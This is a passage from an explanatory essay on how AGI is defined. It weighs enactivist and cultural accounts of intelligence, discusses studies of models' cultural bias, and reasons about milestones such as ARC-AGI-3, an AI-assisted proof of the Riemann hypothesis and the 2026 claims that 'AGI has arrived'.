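A thermostat measures only how far the room is from the target temperature now, whereas a reinforcement learner can discover that a move which looked bad led to success ten steps later. Rafiee and Sutton consider this ability an important part of having standards of success. Researchers have also built agents that reward themselves for learning to predict or control something new. But in Rafiee and Sutton's view, no such system has standards that arise from its own organisation.

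They are less convincing about language models, which they say imitate human text and cannot evaluate their own output without outside signals. Most developers now add reinforcement learning, and an agent that runs a program and reads the error message is learning from the results of its own action. This does not affect their main point, since people still choose what to reward.

Rafiee and Sutton admit that they have not made the enactive ideas precise enough to test. They leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned abilities, and whether a software agent with tools has a body. The answers matter a great deal because, if looking after a battery is enough, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already maintains itself.

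### Does intelligence need something at stake?

The most direct reply to enactivists is that engineers could build a machine with something at stake. One example would be a software agent that has to earn money to rent the computers it runs on, and that nobody will restart if it goes broke. Its survival would depend on what it did, in the real world as well as in a simulation. Enactivists could object that the agent buys its parts ready-made, while a body builds itself out of food. Even so, their theory allows in principle for a machine that meets its requirements, so premise 3 describes today's programs, not all possible programs.

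Others deny that staying alive creates real purposes. *Living systems* accepts that organisms and their environments continually shape each other, but argues that this does not justify enactivists' talk of purposes. Barrett asks whether the theory explains genuine purpose or only a convincing appearance of it. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and it can easily go out, yet nobody thinks that going out is bad for the flame. Enactivists can answer that a flame, unlike an organism, makes no boundary and does not regulate itself. Critics can still ask why these differences would make anything matter to the organism.

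Human goals complicate this view further because people sometimes pursue them at the cost of their lives. A hunger striker, for example, is not trying to keep her body going. *Transforming Agency* allows for this by counting mental life and a "mesh of habits" that preserves its own identity among the things an agent maintains, so the striker may be maintaining herself as a political activist. This account of people is plausible, but it makes machines harder to exclude, because an AI assistant with a lasting memory and settled ways of working might also have something like habits to maintain.

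Another reply is to accept that only living things care but deny that intelligence requires caring. Caring may be necessary for having interests, and deleting a chess program does not harm it the way starving a dog harms the dog. But the program could still find a checkmate that its owner missed. Enactivists answer that people invented chess and decided that checkmate was worth finding, so the program's purpose comes from them. That is correct, and it is also true of language models. Yet a junior lawyer also spends the day on questions someone else chose, and nobody doubts that answering them takes intelligence. The reply therefore works against premise 1 if intelligence means solving problems, including unfamiliar ones, but it is weaker if intelligence includes deciding, without instructions, which problems are worth solving.

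Critics also suspect that enactive theory makes "no machine is intelligent" true by definition. If cognition is sense-making, and sense-making requires self-maintenance, then no performance test could show that a language model has cognition. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this by modelling agency as a way of being embedded in an environment, without assuming that agents must be alive or conscious. Its definition leaves open whether artificial agents exist.

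Enactivists have a partial answer. Froese and Ziemke's requirements concern how a system is organised, so a machine could meet them whatever it was made of. Any definition of intelligence also excludes something by choice, as Chollet's excludes skill that comes from practice alone. But a definition needs some reason in its favour. The enactivists' reason, which could be wrong, is that self-maintenance explains why living things cope so flexibly with a changing world.

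Froese and Ziemke predict that a self-producing system will be unusually robust, because it maintains even the mechanisms that keep it stable. To test this, an experimenter could put two robots with the same learning method, only one of which produced and repaired itself, in situations nobody had planned for. If the self-producing robot coped no better, apart from repairing damage, that would count against the enactive view. The experiment first requires someone to produce such a robot, which is the hard problem of enactive AI.

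Machines with nothing at stake could provide evidence sooner. Suppose one ran a hospital kitchen for two years with only a general instruction to feed the patients well. Suppose also that it noticed a new supplier's labels left out sesame, stopped producing a report that nobody read, and saw that some patients weren't eating because they couldn't open the yoghurt. This would be strong evidence that a system can find what is relevant without having to keep itself alive. Jaeger and colleagues could still say that the machine was only mimicking relevance realization, but their disagreement with others would no longer be about what it could do.

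## What culture contributes to intelligence and to its measurement

Enactive theory starts from a single organism that keeps itself alive. But a woman who runs a hospital kitchen also relies on recipes, written labels and arithmetic that she got from other people. Some psychologists and anthropologists think that, besides giving her facts and tools, other people taught her how to think. If so, an account of human intelligence that covers only one brain and its data is incomplete, and "human-level" may mean different things in different societies.

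### How other people might build a mind

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued around 1930 that each of a child's higher mental skills appears twice, first between people and then inside the child. For example, a father might ask his daughter where the straight edges go while they do a jigsaw together. Some months later she asks the same question aloud while working alone, and eventually she asks it silently. Because he thought such reasoning began as conversation, Vygotsky wanted to measure what children could do with help as well as what they could do alone.

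The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. People copy one another accurately enough that an improvement usually survives until somebody adds the next one. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but their techniques rarely become more complex over generations. Moll and Tomasello (2007) combined this idea with Vygotsky's and argued that regular cooperation leads children to construct "uniquely powerful forms of cognitive representation".

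Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, emphasises how little people need to understand about the methods they use. One of his examples is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon grate it, wash it and leave parts of it to stand for days before baking. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste but leave enough poison to make people ill years later, so a cook who skipped the extra steps would see nothing wrong at the time. Henrich thinks much of what looks like individual cleverness comes from a stock of such methods, which groups built up by copying whatever worked. The stock includes tools for thinking, such as number words and maps.

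Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that people learn some of their mental mechanisms from others, as well as the information those mechanisms process. Reading is her clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a brain system for reading, yet literate adults have a brain region that responds especially to written words. Heyes thinks people learn to imitate, use language and understand other minds in a similar way.

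A small study of deaf adults in Nicaragua supports her view on understanding other minds. Their sign language was new, and the older signers had few signs for thinking and knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that these signers were poor at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, and that they improved as they learned more of these signs. The signs may have created the ability or helped people use one they already had.

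In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Some of the data came from countries that had raised the school-leaving age, so the result cannot be explained only by more intelligent children staying in school longer. Schooling, a cultural practice, therefore raises scores on intelligence tests, though it may improve particular skills more than general ability.

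### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply have better general intelligence than apes, young children should beat apes at every kind of mental task. If humans mainly have a talent for learning from others, children who are too young for school should be ahead only on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each of them spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. These are some of the average success rates:

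| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Use a stick to get a reward that is out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Find a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solve a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Work out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

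The pattern fits the second prediction well. Herrmann and Tomasello's team call their explanation the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On this view, children start with special skills for learning from others, which let them absorb everything else their society knows. A child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

Herrmann and colleagues note, as a complication, that the children also did better than the apes at physical tasks that required them to work out a hidden cause, such as the noise task. Humans may therefore have a general talent for reasoning about unseen causes, including other people's thoughts.

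The children had also spent two and a half years among adults who talked to them, pointed things out and showed them how to do things. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, but didn't have the same upbringing. The experiment therefore can't separate Tomasello's view that children evolved these social skills from Heyes's view that they learn many of them. The children matched chimpanzees with an average age of ten on the physical tasks, but the experiment tested each child at only one age, so it doesn't show how much of their later progress would come from culture and how much from a growing brain.

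### Is culture only more data?

A defender of the computation-plus-data thesis can accept nearly all of this and reply that culture is unusually good data. Earlier generations tried many methods, discarded most of those that failed and passed on what they learned. A child can learn long multiplication in a few weeks, though mathematicians took centuries to develop it. Correction is information too, since a pupil learns from a teacher's red mark that an answer was wrong, much as a language model learns from a low reward.

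Models have also learned a lot about culture that nobody set out to teach them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) cites a study in which models estimated everyday American norms more accurately than most of the human participants.

The opposing view extends Birhane and McGann's argument about language to culture as a whole, holding that people do it together and text records only part of it. A child who learns a game learns how one *ought* to play as well as how people usually play. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues showed in 2008 that even two- and three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a newly learned game wrongly. People also make commitments to one another. A man who promises to collect a friend from the airport is obliged to do it, whereas a program trained on a million promises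 can predict that he will turn up but takes on no obligation by doing so.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling's own results show how incomplete the written record may be. They asked GPT-5 and three later models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a funeral. They compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

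The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. They generally did better when people who objected to a behaviour tended to call it vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about differences of this kind. People don't need to write down norms that everyone around them already knows, such as how loudly to talk on a bus.

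This is good evidence that models lack some cultural knowledge or fail to use it, but it doesn't show that the knowledge could never be data. The survey recorded those unwritten norms as numbers, and a developer could train a model on them. A person in Stockholm might also guess badly at what Algerians think of eating in a library. Someone who moves to Algiers learns such norms from raised eyebrows and awkward silences, and a machine that spent time among people could learn them the same way.

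Promises are harder to treat as data, because being bound by one is different from knowing about it. But it is unclear how much of intelligence depends on being bound. A tax adviser, for example, needs to understand a contract whether or not she has signed it.

Cultural theories therefore don't challenge the possibility reading, but they do challenge the explanatory reading if it covers only one brain, since much of the explanation for why people can multiply lies in other people. A defender can widen the reading to include whole groups, because people who correct one another may also be carrying out a computation. For the engineering reading, cultural theories suggest that more text may be the wrong kind of data to add.

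### Models as cultural technologies

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a language model is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model similarly condenses what millions of people have written. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

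Farrell and colleagues contrast these technologies with intelligent agents, which explore a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals. They accept that a machine could do this in principle, but wrote that existing machines were very far from it and that making large models bigger would not help.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik had already tested part of this view. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which requires contact with the world. They asked children aged three to seven, adults and several models how to draw a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a round-bottomed teapot, which would work; and a stove. In a comparison task, they asked which object went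 best with a compass.

| | Picks the associated object when asked what goes together | Picks the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 59% |
| text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 60% | 9% |

The oldest model scored well below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so the association with the missing tool was misleading it. GPT-4 mostly avoided that mistake. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation. But Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) observed in *Reasoning about Affordances* that GPT-4 scored closer to the children than the children did to the adults.

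Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems with an extra misleading option, such as a screwdriver when the best available tool for hammering in a nail was a saucepan. When they told GPT-4o to assess each object before choosing, it was right 85 per cent of the time, about the same as 100 British adults. Without that instruction, it scored about 12 points lower than people. So the original gap depended partly on how the examiner asked the question, and it closed within two years.

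*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's paper, also describes experiments with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right blocks are on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks, but language models given a written account of the children's trials struggled to do so.

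The games in ARC-AGI-3 are like elaborate blicket detectors, and GPT-6 Astra usually finished them in fewer actions than people did. A month later, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The AI cannot have copied that result from its training text, because experts did not know such an algorithm existed.

Defenders of the cultural view could answer that the algorithm draws on decades of published mathematics. Any mathematician's discovery does too, as Henrich's account of human culture implies, so this doesn't separate machines from people. A better defence is that today's systems no longer just summarise text, because they also learn by reinforcement. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik explicitly counted reinforcement learning among the methods for finding out what is true, as opposed to passing on what others think. On this reading, their distinction was sound, but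 engineers have since combined both kinds of method in the same system.

The claim that large models are only cultural technologies is much harder to defend for such systems. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restated the view in May 2026, before both results, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The new results don't refute that narrower claim, because people chose the hypothesis and built the games. Mathematics and games also provide quick, clear feedback, so the results don't show whether machines can innovate as well where feedback is slow and confusing, as it was for the first people to process cassava.

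### Which answer is the intelligent one?

If culture shapes how people think, a test may reward the habits of the society in which it was written. Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Soviet Central Asia in 1931 and 1932. He showed them a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which three were alike. One peasant insisted on keeping the log because the tools were useless without wood. When Luria told him that another man had left it out, he said that man probably had plenty of firewood. People who have been to school usually leave out the log because the other three are tools.

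Luria found that 21 of 26 illiterate peasants grouped objects only by how people use them together, while all 12 young people with a year or two of school grouped them by category. He also told villagers that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Some replied that they had never been there and couldn't say.

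Luria concluded that schooling and new kinds of work had changed how people reasoned. But refusing to describe unseen bears on a stranger's word is also sensible, and courts expect the same of witnesses. The villagers may have been able to make the inference without seeing why anyone would want them to.

In the 1960s and 1970s Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and colleagues asked Kpelle farmers in Liberia to sort 20 objects, including foods and tools. The farmers put a knife with an orange, because a knife cuts an orange, and explained that a wise man would do it that way. When an exasperated researcher asked how a fool would do it, they made neat piles of food and tools. This is an anecdote about a few people, but it suggests that a low score can come from a different idea of what a good answer is.

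Communities also differ in what they count as intelligence. Elena Grigorenko, Robert Sternberg and colleagues found that Luo speakers in rural Kenya used four main words for it. *Rieko* means knowledge and skill, *luoro* respect, *winjo* understanding how to handle real-life problems, and *paro* initiative. Only the first is close to what a school exam measures. In a related study, the team tested 85 children on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which is valuable where most children have parasites. Children who knew more about these medicines tended to do worse on vocabulary tests, perhaps because some families put more effort into traditional knowledge and others into school.

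Definitions of AGI that refer to "a well-educated adult" or to people who finished secondary school are therefore specific to cultures with formal schooling. That is reasonable for a machine that will do office work, but such definitions are a poor basis for claims about the human mind in general, because most people who ever lived never went to school.

### Whose answers models give

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked which people language models resemble. They put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, 1,000 times each, and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain and Australia, and furthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States,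 the less its people's answers tended to resemble GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with suitable data.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a sorting task much like Luria's. Someone asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together can choose hair and beard, which are the same kind of thing, or hair and shampoo, which people use together. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Atari told MacAndrew that the survey results were largely unchanged with newer models and with questions in Spanish (*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, 2026).

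Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the bias but raise doubts about how precisely anyone can measure it. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models, most of them small, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on a standard map of national values. All ten, including four Chinese models, landed on the side that emphasises self-expression over survival, where Western countries cluster. But changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. The results therefore support the claim that these models lean Western, but are too imprecise to establish that a model is closer to Dutch values than to Canadian ones.

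*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports how three leading models advised people in ten countries on personal dilemmas. The advice was more individualist than survey answers from those countries, especially in Nigeria. The exception was Japan, where the models leaned towards a traditional stereotype and gave advice that was less individualist than the survey answers.

Farrell and colleagues warned that models could make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate about whatever is most common in their training data. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) provides some support for this. When researchers had a large model imitate survey respondents, its answers kept 70 to 87 per cent of the real variety of opinion within Western countries but only 11 to 60 per cent elsewhere. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant widened the gap.

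Having Western opinions is not a lack of ability, and most people also hold the opinions of the society they grew up in. The bias is relevant to intelligence when a task depends on understanding other people. A system that does well at calculus is still making a mistake if it advises a Nigerian family as if they lived in Utrecht.

### What seems to be the same everywhere

Other evidence suggests that human abilities have much in common across cultures. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham reanalysed 97 sets of test results from 31 non-Western countries, covering more than 50,000 people. In 94 of the sets, the general factor *g* emerged from the correlations between tests. This makes it hard to dismiss general intelligence as a Western invention.

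But this finding concerns only differences between people who took the same tests, and most of those tests resemble schoolwork. If they had included a test of herbal medicine, some of the correlations might have been negative, as they were in Kenya. Finding a general factor in two countries also doesn't mean that a score of 100 indicates the same ability in both.

The most dramatic evidence of culture's influence once came from vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer when the fins at its ends spread outwards than when they fold back along it. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 societies and found that the illusion was strong among American students but almost absent among San foragers in the Kalahari. They suggested that people learn to see the illusion by living among buildings with square corners. If culture could change even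 how long a line looks, we would be unlikely to find any fixed human standard.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly wrong. When shown the illusion, guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line that people see as longer. Pigeons, horses and lizards did the same in similar experiments. People born blind experience the illusion after surgery gives them sight, before they have spent years looking at corners. The older evidence is also less consistent than textbooks suggest. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest-dwelling groups in India saw the illusion more strongly than English people did.

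Amir and Firestone make a strong case that culture does not create this illusion, and they extend the argument to several others. Culture may still affect vision in other ways. Psychologists have since reported that city dwellers in Britain and America see some other figures very differently from villagers in rural Namibia, including the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines appear to slope.

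We could therefore probably call a machine "human-level" at judging the length of lines without specifying a country, but we would have to specify one for a machine that judges when it is rude to laugh.

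## How the definition decides what a milestone shows

Suppose a new system learns fifty unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. One researcher thinks AGI has probably arrived, another barely changes her mind, and a third thinks the result is irrelevant. All three may be reasoning well from different definitions of AGI.

A result is evidence that a system is AGI only so far as it is likelier if the system is AGI than if it is not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which determines how much someone should change their mind:

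$$\frac{P(\text{AGI given the result})}{P(\text{not AGI given the result})} = \frac{P(\text{AGI})}{P(\text{not AGI})} \times \frac{P(\text{result if AGI})}{P(\text{result if not AGI})}$$

The definition sets both probabilities in the last fraction because it determines which systems count as AGI. Here is the video game example with made-up numbers for three people who each began 20 per cent confident that the system was AGI.

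| Definition | Chance of the result if AGI | Chance if not AGI | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new skills efficiently | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 25% |
| Being a living, self-maintaining agent | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |

A confidence of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by a ratio of 8 gives odds of 8 to 4, or a confidence of about 67 per cent. The ratio is high under the learning definition because few poor learners could master fifty new games. It is close to 1 under the economic definition because many systems that can't do most jobs might also master them. It is exactly 1 under the enactive definition because a machine can be good at games whether or not it keeps itself alive. In practice, the three people would also start with different levels of confidence, and an enactivist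 might start near zero.

Failing a test can be much more informative than passing it. Suppose 95 per cent of AGIs would pass a test, but so would 40 per cent of other systems. If we start out 20 per cent confident that a system is AGI, a pass raises our confidence to only 37 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 2 per cent. ARC Prize takes a similar view of its own tests.

### Six milestones under four definitions

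The next table gives rough judgements of how strongly six milestones support the claim that the system involved is AGI. "None" means the likelihood ratio is about 1.

| Milestone | Learns efficiently | Matches an educated adult | Outperforms people at most valuable work | Living agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | none | none | none | none |
| GPT-4.5 passes as human in a Turing test, 2025 | none | weak | weak | none |
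| Claude and a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | weak to moderate | almost none | weak | none |
| Leading models master ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | strong | moderate | weak | none |
| Agents attempt paid work, 2026 | weak | moderate | for on short tasks, against on long projects | none |
| Robots do some housework, 2026 | weak | none | weak, and only if manual work counts | none |

In 1960 someone could reasonably have thought that playing chess well was strong evidence of general intelligence, because everyone who played chess well could also hold a conversation and cook dinner. Deep Blue could do neither, so its win showed that a narrow machine could play superb chess, and the ratio for chess fell to about 1.

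The ARC-AGI-3 row varies most, for the reasons in the video game example. In the row on paid work, the evidence is mixed under the economic definition. Leading models equal professionals on most of GDPval's tasks but fail on most of the longer freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A system that outperformed people at most valuable work would probably not fail so often. Housework is irrelevant to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which leaves out physical skills.

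Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego ran the Turing test in the table. Interrogators exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Erika Johnson, who writes for the university, reports that the interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the real people.

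However, Jones and Bergen had told the model to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of the time. GPT-4o won 21 per cent, slightly less than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions. The result therefore depends heavily on how well a machine plays a character. Passing is some evidence of broad knowledge and fluent language, but a five-minute chat doesn't test most of what an educated adult can do.

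### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

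The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

It was the latest in a series of AI results in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, starts the series in May, when OpenAI's AI settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September it solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each for solving that problem and the Riemann hypothesis. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

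Few people expected the Riemann proof so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that expert forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay problems by the end of the year. But a surprising result is not necessarily evidence of AGI. If an AGI and a system with an extraordinary talent for mathematics were equally unlikely to produce the proof, it doesn't help us tell which one did.

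This is why such a famous achievement counts for almost nothing under the educated-adult definition. Hardly any educated adult could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the proof would not add to the score. It could count for more under the learning definition, depending on how the proof works. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they are fairly sure that solving it takes a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If the proof contains such an idea, Claude may have gone well beyond what it had read, but nobody knows yet whether it does. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

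Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof does not show that AGI has arrived. He points out that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months, which would have been unnecessary if Claude were AGI. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over many years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory, which was amazing but did not lead to much else.

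His point about guidance is good, because a team's achievement is not the same as one member's. But it is unclear how much of the guidance Claude needed. According to McBurnett, Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that most of the 377 results the magazine counted in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. So AI can now do a good deal of original mathematics without months of expert help, whatever Alpöge contributed to this proof. Needing guidance is also weak evidence against AGI under the educated-adult definition, since an educated adult would have needed far more.

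The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could not draft a letter, whereas Claude models can also write software, do some paid work and learn unfamiliar games. But those abilities are the evidence of generality, and the proof adds little to that evidence. Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The definition of "proof" is also disputed. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible to people and help them understand. By that definition, 17 million lines that nobody has read through are not a proof. Their definition describes what mathematicians hope to get from a proof, but it has little bearing on Claude's abilities. The checkers have established that the hypothesis is true, and Claude did much of the work of establishing it.

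### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later say that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In another interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

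On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and was replying to the head of the company that built one of its data centres. Huang had declared AGI before, and TechSpot (2026) thought he sounded both times as if he was trying to sell more chips.

Brockman and Huang's commercial interest doesn't make their claims false, but the claims are hard to assess because neither man defined AGI. OpenAI has published two definitions, one about valuable work and one about being generally smarter than humans, and Brockman did not choose between them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

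Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not. He may well be right, but how much such a failure matters also depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI has to match every human mental ability, one failure rules Astra out. But Morris and colleagues propose that it only has to match most of them, which would allow a few such failures.

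The AGI Society, which publishes research on the subject, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, including Turing's game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace test. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The society concluded that no test of AGI was generally accepted, and that nobody had tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. OpenAI had reported scores on many other benchmarks, including 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

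The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier-Stokes proof, and Astra only helped put it into a form that a computer could check. But OpenAI announced the result within days of Brockman's claim, which made it easy to credit Astra with the proof.

Combining systems can make a collection of specialists look general. If one program translates, another plays chess and a third drives a car, their owner can truthfully say "our AI" does all three, but nobody should expect the translation program to learn to drive. This mistake is hard to avoid entirely. For example, the society's own comparison had only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace test, and marked it as such. OpenAI's charter definition might allow abilities to be combined across systems anyway, because it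 uses the plural "systems".

### The argument that general intelligence is already here

Seven months before Astra, four researchers at UC San Diego had made a much more careful case that AI has general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, start from an informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They do not think there is an exact threshold. People are clear examples of general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, so it is possible to recognise clear cases without one. Johnson and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describe the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

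1. Individual people have general intelligence, though none of them knows everything or can do everything.
2. We recognise it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Language models now provide at least as much evidence of the same kind.
4. So by the same standard, language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second, expert level includes winning gold medals at international olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third, superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February, they judged that the best models had reached the first two levels. They did not require the third for general intelligence, since very few people reach it.

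Chen and colleagues also answer several objections.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Language models have no body | People would call an alien who spoke to us only by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They don't set their own goals | An oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent |
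| They need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year |
| They make things up | People have false memories and state them confidently |

The answer about bodies rebuts the view that intelligence requires moving around or making coffee. It does not rebut the claim that a body is necessary for learning, because Hawking became ill as a young man, after he had learned about the world in the usual way. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, objected that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it a bias towards humans when critics mention human abilities that involve the body.

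Their answer about goals is reasonable if general intelligence means the ability to solve problems that other people set. It is less convincing under their own definition if human cognitive tasks include running a project for months without waiting for the next question. The two chess masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to do better. The chess argument therefore holds only if intelligence means skill already acquired, which Chollet denies.

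By late 2026, Chen and colleagues could have given a better answer about learning. Leading models now work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people do, though they still need enormous training beforehand.

The third step is the weakest, because the same behaviour can be stronger evidence about a person than about a machine. A student who passes a calculus exam will almost certainly remember the next day that she took it, but GPT-5 could do the calculus without being able to form lasting memories.

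The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote on Daily Nous that a shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should be more careful if she knows that people have been making convincing imitations. He goes further and says that no output alone could ever show intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could produce the same answers. This conclusion depends on defining intelligence partly by how a system works, which Legg and Hutter do not do, so they would call the table intelligent.

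Chen and colleagues can fix the argument by testing machines directly for each ability that people usually have together. Since February, such tests have strengthened their case on learning and mathematics, but less so on lasting memory and long projects. The claim about "almost all" cognitive tasks therefore still goes beyond the evidence.

### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Nature later published a short response, and Marcus posted a longer version on his website. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues confuse doing well at tasks with being intelligent. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones, and that others have since weakened the term.

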